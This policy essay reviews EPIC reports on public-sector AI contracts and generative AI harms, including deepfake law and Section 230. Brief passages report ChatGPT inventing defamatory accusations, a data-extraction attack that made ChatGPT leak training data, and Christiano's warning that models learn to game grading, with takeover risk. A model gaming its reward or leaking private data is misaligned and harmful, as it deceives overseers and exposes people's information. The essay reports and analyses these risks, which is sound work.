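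The state falsely accused over 40,000 people. Three years after buying the system, it agreed in a settlement to stop relying on the automated findings. Kim and Kesari report that 93 percent of the accusations were false and that a class action settled for $20 million. They give the number of false accusations as 34,000 in one place and 40,000 in another. Fergusson gives the contract price as $47 million in his text and $88.9 million in his table, perhaps because the state kept paying for maintenance.

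MiDAS is the strongest case in the report because, unlike the D.C. inventory, it includes wrong results, an agency that acted on them, and people who were plainly worse off. The mistakes were also so crude that a trial on a few hundred old claims with known outcomes would probably have exposed the 93 percent error rate before the agency accused anyone.

Michigan's contract did let the state audit the vendor's finances, privacy practices and data security, but those audits wouldn't show whether the system was accusing the wrong people. The state has since hired Deloitte to replace MiDAS with uFACTS, which is projected to cost about $78 million over ten years. Under the new contract, Deloitte must deposit its source code with an outside agent, who can check that it is complete and matches the software. Fergusson offers this as a path toward better audits. Kim and Kesari think that neither contract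 had meaningful provisions for transparency, bias testing or independent audits of performance. They are closer to the truth, because verifying the deposited code doesn't test whether it makes correct decisions, though an auditor with access to the code could run those tests.

### COMPAS

COMPAS, a tool from Northpointe (now Equivant), scores how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Fergusson writes that only 20 percent of the people it predicted would commit violent crimes did so. He adds that Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white ones to get a high score, which raised their bail and lengthened their time in jail. His source is *Machine Bias*, a 2016 ProPublica investigation of the tool's use in Florida.

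The second claim misstates ProPublica's finding, which was about mistakes. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be labeled higher risk. This is a stronger charge than a difference in scores, which could reflect a real difference in rearrest rates. Fergusson leaves out Northpointe's reply that a given score corresponded to about the same reoffending rate for both groups. ProPublica's finding and Northpointe's reply can both be true, as in the example with invented numbers for D.C.'s pretrial score. A gap in scores also doesn't show that judges set higher bail because of the scores.

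His account of a Wisconsin case is more useful. Eric Loomis argued that a court had violated his right to due process by using COMPAS in his sentencing. The state's supreme court ruled against him in 2016 because the lower court had also considered other factors. When he asked the U.S. Supreme Court to take the case, the federal government opposed him, arguing in part that "it is unclear how COMPAS accounts for gender." The government was using the secrecy Loomis had objected to as a reason not to hear his case. Wisconsin's $5.8 million contract for the tool is the only COMPAS contract in EPIC's table.

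### The four recommendations

Fergusson first recommends independent audits, which could include tests in situations where people tend to show bias. He would have agencies ask vendors about a system's limits during bidding and require continued testing in the contract. He wants to ban a few uses instead, including software that purportedly reads emotions and biometric surveillance that compares one person with a whole database.

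Fergusson also wants states to require certain contract terms by law, so that agencies don't have to negotiate for them. These terms would limit what vendors do with data afterwards, make vendors report on how their systems work, let agencies take over a system or stop using it, and guarantee human review. Human review would have helped most in California and Michigan, but only if the reviewers had time to look at each case and felt free to overrule the software. Fergusson observes that judges often side with automated results because those results seem more objective than a caseworker's evidence.

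The third recommendation, notice and recourse, has the best support from the courts. In 2019 three disabled people in Arkansas lost some or all of their Medicaid home care after the state adopted an automated assessment. They had trouble getting information about the tool, so they challenged the lack of proper notice and a hearing rather than the tool's accuracy. They won, and the state settled for $500,000. In Idaho a federal court held that due process required the state to share information about how an assessment tool worked. These cases show that people can sometimes win under existing law, so a new private right of action would help most when someone wants to sue over the error itself. Fergusson suggests that states could take a shortcut without legislation by adding a contract clause that lets the people a system evaluates enforce the contract. Vendors would probably charge more for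 accepting that risk, and he doesn't estimate how much.

Finally, *Outsourced and Automated* says that agencies that can't afford proper oversight should return to human decisions. It argues that many faulty systems have cost states millions more in litigation than they saved, but gives no figures for the savings. Its example of a state managing without private AI vendors is Oregon, which has run long-term care on its own network of digital systems since 1995, but this supports public ownership more than it supports doing without automation.

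### Procurement since 2023

Kim and Kesari identified over 1,000 AI contracts in California, Utah and Florida. EPIC's table has 46 entries for those three states. Growth in contracting or a different definition may explain some of the difference, but the gap strongly suggests that EPIC's count of 621 was a small part of the national total.

*Outsourced and Automated* also classifies 3,771 provisions from 215 contracts. Standard boilerplate made up 77 percent, transparency provisions 5.3 percent, cybersecurity 3 percent, and fairness and accountability 2.4 percent. The report treats this as proof that most contracts lack such protections, but shares of provisions don't show how many contracts contain them. The 2.4 percent comes to about 90 provisions. If each were in a different contract, some 40 percent of the contracts would have one, but if they were clustered, far fewer would. Because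 any contract is mostly boilerplate, a better measure would be the share of high-risk systems whose contracts require a test of accuracy.

San José's privacy office sorts purchases by risk. It approves low-risk purchases quickly. For high-risk ones, it assesses the likely impact and requires the vendor to fill in a fact sheet on training data, performance and updates. In 2023 the city launched the GovAI Coalition, which now has more than 3,000 members from 900 agencies and bars vendors from its procurement committee. Kim and Kesari want states to copy the San José process and to renew contracts only after a system passes a test. They also cite Colorado's AI Act as a foundation, although the state had replaced it the month before their memo came out.

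In Maine, Forbes found that privacy terms still vary widely from contract to contract. Towns that use license plate cameras from Flock keep ownership of their data but grant the company a perpetual, irrevocable license to use it. A cooperative agreement that the state joined in 2016 gained a privacy section in 2025, but it still has no data minimization rule. Forbes wants a law that would make every technology vendor accept a code of conduct with seven terms:

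- data minimization
- limits on the purposes for which a vendor may use data
- state ownership of the data
- cybersecurity standards
- independent audits
- proof on request that the product works
- termination and deletion of data after a breach of contract

The proof requirement improves on privacy terms alone, and it might have stopped MiDAS if Michigan had imposed it. But the list omits two protections from the 2023 report, human review and notice to the people affected. A vendor could meet all seven terms while a state suspended benefits because of a flag no one had checked, as California did. Rules also need someone to enforce them. Maine has banned facial recognition since 2021, yet Houlton, a town of about 6,000 people, installed cameras capable of it and removed them only after reporting and public pressure.

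Forbes worries that large vendors could refuse a small state's terms. NASPO's master contracts offer a way around this, because a clause in one applies to every state that buys through it. Kim and Kesari think a NASPO working group could draft model clauses within 12 months.

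## Generating Harms: two reports on generative AI

EPIC's two reports on generative AI draw mostly on news stories, court decisions and academic research, whereas its studies of D.C. agencies and state contracts were based on government records. In *Generating Harms*, Fergusson, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2023) set out to cover the technology's documented and "anticipated" harms as of May 15, 2023, half a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

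The report has chapters on eight areas: the manipulation of information, harassment, data collection, data security, intellectual property, climate change, labor, and market power. Each chapter gives background, lists harms with examples, and proposes remedies. EPIC sorted the harms using two existing lists. The law professors Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove divide privacy harms into physical, economic, reputational, psychological, autonomy, discrimination, and relationship harms. Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist who studies bias in facial recognition, lists the harms of algorithms as loss of opportunity, economic loss, and social stigmatization.

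In one example, ChatGPT put a law professor on a list of scholars accused of sexual harassment, although nobody had accused him. Under EPIC's scheme this is a reputational harm, and it could also be a psychological harm and a loss of opportunity. EPIC (2023) wanted to give readers "a common lexicon" for such cases. Ben Winters told Hendrix (2023), in *Responsible Release and Accountability for Generative AI Systems*, that the debate focused too much on abstract future harms, and that specific categories would keep policy responses from being vague.

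The categories make injuries easier to name, but they don't rank them or separate harms that have happened from those EPIC expects. The examples also vary in quality. The news site CNET had to correct 41 of 77 articles it had produced with AI, which is a clear error rate for one publisher. Google's Bard chatbot repeated 78 of 100 conspiracy theories without context, but the testers were trying to get it to do so. Their result shows that Bard had weak safeguards, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary users saw falsehoods. EPIC also cites a survey in which half of companies used ChatGPT and 48 percent had replaced workers with it. If both figures covered all the companies, nearly every company that used ChatGPT would have replaced someone, so the 48 percent probably refers only to the companies that used it.

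### Deepfakes

A deepfake is a realistic AI-generated image, video or recording of someone doing or saying something they didn't. In 2018 a pornographic deepfake of Rana Ayyub, an Indian investigative journalist, spread online. Someone leaked her address and phone number, and she received death and rape threats.

Suppose a woman finds a sexual deepfake of herself that a stranger made from her vacation photos. She may never learn who he is, since many platforms let people post anonymously. If she does identify him, EPIC expects her to face several legal problems.

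Many laws against nonconsensual pornography apply only if the person who published it meant to cause harm. The federal cyberstalking statute and California's impersonation law also require harmful intent. A man who made a pornographic video of a woman for his own enjoyment, and never expected her to see it, may not have broken any of these laws.

She could sue for invasion of privacy, but two of the usual claims require the defendant to have pried into or revealed something private. The stranger used photos she had posted herself, and the scene he showed never happened. A claim over the use of her likeness may fail because some courts require proof of economic injury or commercial gain. "False light," a claim about highly offensive falsehoods, fits better, but the stranger could raise a First Amendment defense. The claim might also fail if the video were openly labeled as fake, however humiliating,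 because viewers wouldn't be led to believe anything false.

Defamation is harder to prove for public figures, who must show that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. EPIC argued that convincing deepfakes make this even harder to show. That is true for people who repost a video they believe is real, but not for whoever made it, since they know it is fake.

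EPIC wanted lawmakers to expand privacy or copyright claims to cover fictional depictions made with reckless disregard for the effect on the victim. It also proposed a lower standard of intent in criminal law and stricter rules for authenticating evidence in court. It did not ask for a general ban on deepfakes, which it thought might violate the First Amendment. Copyright can already help a victim who took the source photo herself, but if a friend took it, the friend normally owns the rights.

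Federal law has since closed part of the gap. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish a sexual deepfake of an identifiable adult without consent if the publisher intended harm or the publication caused it. Because causing harm is enough, the act largely solves the intent problem. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. But the act doesn't cover making a deepfake, and it gives victims no right to sue.

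Minnesota has gone further by regulating the tools, which avoids the problem of anonymity because the state can find a company much more easily than a victim can find a stranger. According to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026), a state ban on apps and websites that let users make nonconsensual sexual images began on August 1, with fines of $500,000. Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026) reported that on September 4 a federal judge refused to block the ban, even though the Justice Department had sided with Elon Musk's xAI. Women are also suing in California over sexual deepfakes made with Musk's chatbot Grok, and Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reported that the judge declined to pause the case or move it to Texas.

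### Section 230

Section 230, a US law, shields online services from being treated as the publisher of information that others provide. If someone defames a neighbor on Facebook, the neighbor can sue the author but generally not Meta. The law's effect on AI companies depends on whether a chatbot's answer counts as the company's own information or someone else's.

In *Generating Harms*, EPIC observes that courts apply Section 230 claim by claim, so it covers some claims about generative AI but not others. EPIC thinks it should not apply when a company designed its product carelessly, failed to warn users or misused personal data, because those claims treat the company as having broken its own duty, not as a publisher.

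Other claims are about what the tool wrote. The law protects a company only for information from another "information content provider," which it defines to include anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. No third party supplied the accusation that ChatGPT invented against the law professor, so EPIC concluded that OpenAI would have no protection against a defamation claim.

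A company may also be responsible when a user asks for the harmful content. Courts ask whether the company materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. A user who wants a deepfake may supply only ordinary photos and a request, and the tool turns them into something a victim can sue over. EPIC regards that as a material contribution. But if a user types a defamatory sentence and asks the chatbot to repeat it, the company may keep its protection, because the user supplied everything that makes the sentence unlawful.

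The opposing view is that a chatbot rearranges information people have already put online. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* describes the argument that chatbots "remix" their training data, but rejects it when the plaintiff can prove that the falsehood didn't exist before. Reason calls the issue "hotly debated," though Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, agrees that the law doesn't cover AI output. EPIC replied that people who post on public websites haven't necessarily "provided" their words to an AI company, but conceded that search engines get some protection for material that nobody submits to them directly.

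The remix argument is weak for invented accusations but much stronger for summaries. A chatbot that accurately summarizes a defamatory news article and links to it is acting much like a search engine. Under EPIC's rule on repetition, the company might be protected in that case, but the rule doesn't settle how much the chatbot could reword the article before the company lost that protection.

### Product liability

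Product liability law holds companies liable for defects in a product's design, manufacture or marketing. EPIC compared generative AI to the mass-produced goods that shaped this law in the twentieth century, because both can injure many people in the same way.

In 2023 the precedents were mixed. A federal appeals court had held in *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020) that an automated risk model wasn't a product because it wasn't tangible property sold for use or consumption. For the opposite view, EPIC cited Judge Gould's opinion in *Gonzalez v. Google* that social media companies sell products, but didn't mention that he was partly dissenting. EPIC recommended only that lawyers and lawmakers explore the idea, which was reasonable given how little support it had.

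The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* describes *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager who killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot. His family's lawyers argued that the chatbot was a defectively designed product, an argument that could overcome defenses based on Section 230 and the First Amendment. In May 2025 the judge let most of the case proceed, treating the app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned its design.

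### Rulings in 2025 and 2026

Character.AI, the company in *Garcia*, later settled, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026). The claim in the article's summary that courts have "rejected Section 230 for chatbots" goes too far. A commentator told Fortune (2025) that Character.AI had not raised Section 230 and that no court had definitively decided whether it applies to chatbots.

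Companies have good reason to avoid raising Section 230 as a defense. As the Institute for Security and Technology points out, losing on Section 230 would set a precedent against them, and they may be able to win without it. In May 2025 OpenAI won a defamation case in Georgia partly because the court thought a reasonable reader wouldn't have taken ChatGPT's output as fact. Even if EPIC is right about Section 230, a victim still has to prove the underlying claim.

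Two suits against Meta over stock scams offer the clearest support for EPIC's claim-by-claim reading. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, describes how scammers in *Bouck* advertised on Facebook and Instagram, then used WhatsApp groups to persuade people to buy shares that ended up nearly worthless. The plaintiffs alleged that Meta's generative AI had helped write the ads, and in March 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. The same day, she dismissed a companion suit, *Suddeth*, in which the plaintiffs alleged only that Meta's algorithms had amplified the ads. The *Bouck* plaintiffs still lost in June because federal securities law preempted their claims, according to *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) on Eric Goldman's blog.

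In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck sue Google because Bard had allegedly made false statements that he committed sexual assault. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that the judge relied on ordinary defamation law and left the new questions about AI for later. The case is therefore more useful as evidence that such suits can get started than as a guide to Section 230.

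Courts are also narrowing Section 230 outside AI. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts refused to apply it to claims that Instagram's design harms children, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta*. In August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that Section 230 is a defense against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Mike Masnick (2026) criticizes that ruling in *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* because he thinks the law's main value is ending bad cases early. His objection matters for AI too, since a small developer might not be able to afford the legal fees even if it won every case.

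The law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes courts as increasingly reluctant to apply Section 230's liability shield early in AI cases. Free speech may become the bigger obstacle for plaintiffs. A widow who says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan a shooting at Florida State University is arguing that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

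### The recommendations

*Generating Harms* ends with 31 unranked recommendations. They include calls for lawmakers to require audits and data minimization, and not to grant AI companies broad immunity or exempt training on images from copyright. EPIC wanted companies that generate AI output and companies that use it to share responsibility for harm. It also wanted companies to publish the environmental impact of their models and limit generative AI to low-risk settings. That limit would rule out many uses of the chatbots that agencies buy through state contracts.

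Hendrix asked two of the report's contributors for their top three priorities. Winters wanted a ban on deceiving voters, with a private right of action, followed by data minimization and environmental reporting. Calli Schroeder, another EPIC lawyer, gave a list that is much easier to act on without Congress. She wanted organizations to ask whether generative AI was the right tool, trace the data going into it and test what came out.

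EPIC's main proposal for data minimization was to pass the American Data Privacy and Protection Act. A House committee had approved the bill in 2022, but it expired with that Congress in January 2023, months before EPIC's recommendation, and never became law. EPIC thought the bill would restrict the use of personal data to train AI, but it excluded most publicly available information, so it would have done little about companies that collect training data from public web pages. EPIC's alternative was an FTC rule on commercial surveillance. The FTC asked for public comments in 2022 but had not proposed a rule when its leadership changed in January 2025.

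### The 2024 sequel

A year later, Fergusson, Geoghegan and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Harms II*, added chapters on elections, privacy, data degradation and content licensing.

The elections chapter describes robocalls in New Hampshire that imitated President Biden's voice and told Democrats not to vote in the primary. The Federal Communications Commission soon confirmed that such calls were illegal under an existing law. EPIC also describes a fake recording of a Slovak party leader discussing how to rig an election, and notes that his party then lost, though this doesn't show that the recording changed the result.

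The privacy chapter extends the first report's complaint about data collection. Researchers had gotten ChatGPT to reveal personal details from its training data by telling it to repeat a word forever. EPIC again recommended data minimization, which it acknowledged was "fundamentally at odds" with building large datasets from public information without disclosure or consent. The rule would therefore be far more drastic for AI developers than for most companies that privacy bills cover.

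EPIC uses the term "data degradation" for the flood of poor AI content online. It warned that models trained on this content would get worse until they were useless, a process known as model collapse. The leading models have instead become far more capable. EPIC also mentioned the possibility that AI output would improve until people could no longer tell it from real images, and this now looks like the better warning.

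The chapter on licensing raises problems with a remedy suggested in the first report, which was to make developers license the works they train on. EPIC now worried that exclusive deals would shut out smaller developers, and that settlements would keep courts from deciding whether unlicensed training is legal. The people who made the content might also get nothing. Google agreed to pay Reddit $60 million for posts whose writers had no say in the deal. EPIC proposed banning exclusive licenses and requiring either users' consent or that users get a share of the profits.

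The sequel also reviews existing remedies. EPIC doubted that watermarks would work well, because people can remove or forge them, and it noted that companies can easily abandon voluntary commitments. It praised President Biden's executive order on AI as a baseline but warned that a later administration could overturn it, as President Trump did in January 2025.

EPIC charged in its press release *Generative AI Potential Benefits are Overshadowed by Actual Harms* (2024) that companies "have not meaningfully contended with the real-life damage" they were doing. The report does mention some efforts, such as Google's decision to pause Gemini's images of people. EPIC may be right that these were inadequate, but to show it, EPIC would have had to compare companies' safeguards with how often their products still caused harm.

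### Malware and existential risk

In 2023 EPIC wrote that chatbots "cannot (yet)" develop novel malware from scratch, but could soon turn novice hackers into a serious threat. The second claim has held up better than the first. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel. Attackers could therefore do much of the damage EPIC feared without new kinds of malware.

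EPIC was more dismissive of existential risk, the possibility that AI will cause human extinction or permanently take control from people. The first report called such risks "speculative" and long-term, and compared them to the film *I, Robot*. The second report described talk of them as an industry effort to "distract us" from present harms.

That position has become harder to defend. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said there was a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years," according to Forbes Australia. He was concerned that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. This is still a forecast, but it is neither long-term nor based on science fiction. EPIC's suspicion of companies' motives also doesn't bear on whether the danger is real.

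EPIC could take the risk of an AI takeover seriously without giving up much of its program, because people worried about a takeover want many of the same things. EPIC had already recommended independent audits, and it opposed new investment in AI development without comparable spending on evaluation and "control mechanisms." The sequel anticipated further editions, but EPIC's *Generating Harms* page lists only these two reports, so the series has no updated position.

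### Reception

The reports seem to have had little influence outside EPIC. Hendrix published a friendly interview about the first in Tech Policy Press, and beSpacific reposted the announcement of the second under the title *Generating Harms II*. There is little sign that agencies, legislators or scholars have relied on either report, but researchers have used EPIC's study of state contracts in their own proposals.

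Most of the visible citations of the reports are EPIC's own. EPIC attached the first report to its February comments to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency (EPIC, 2024), and both reports to its comments that June (EPIC, 2024). These attachments show how EPIC used the reports in its advocacy, but not that NIST adopted their ideas. The recent Section 230 rulings don't show influence either, even where judges reached results that EPIC had argued for. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill in 2023 to exclude generative AI from Section 230, but his blanket exclusion differs from EPIC's claim-by-claim approach.
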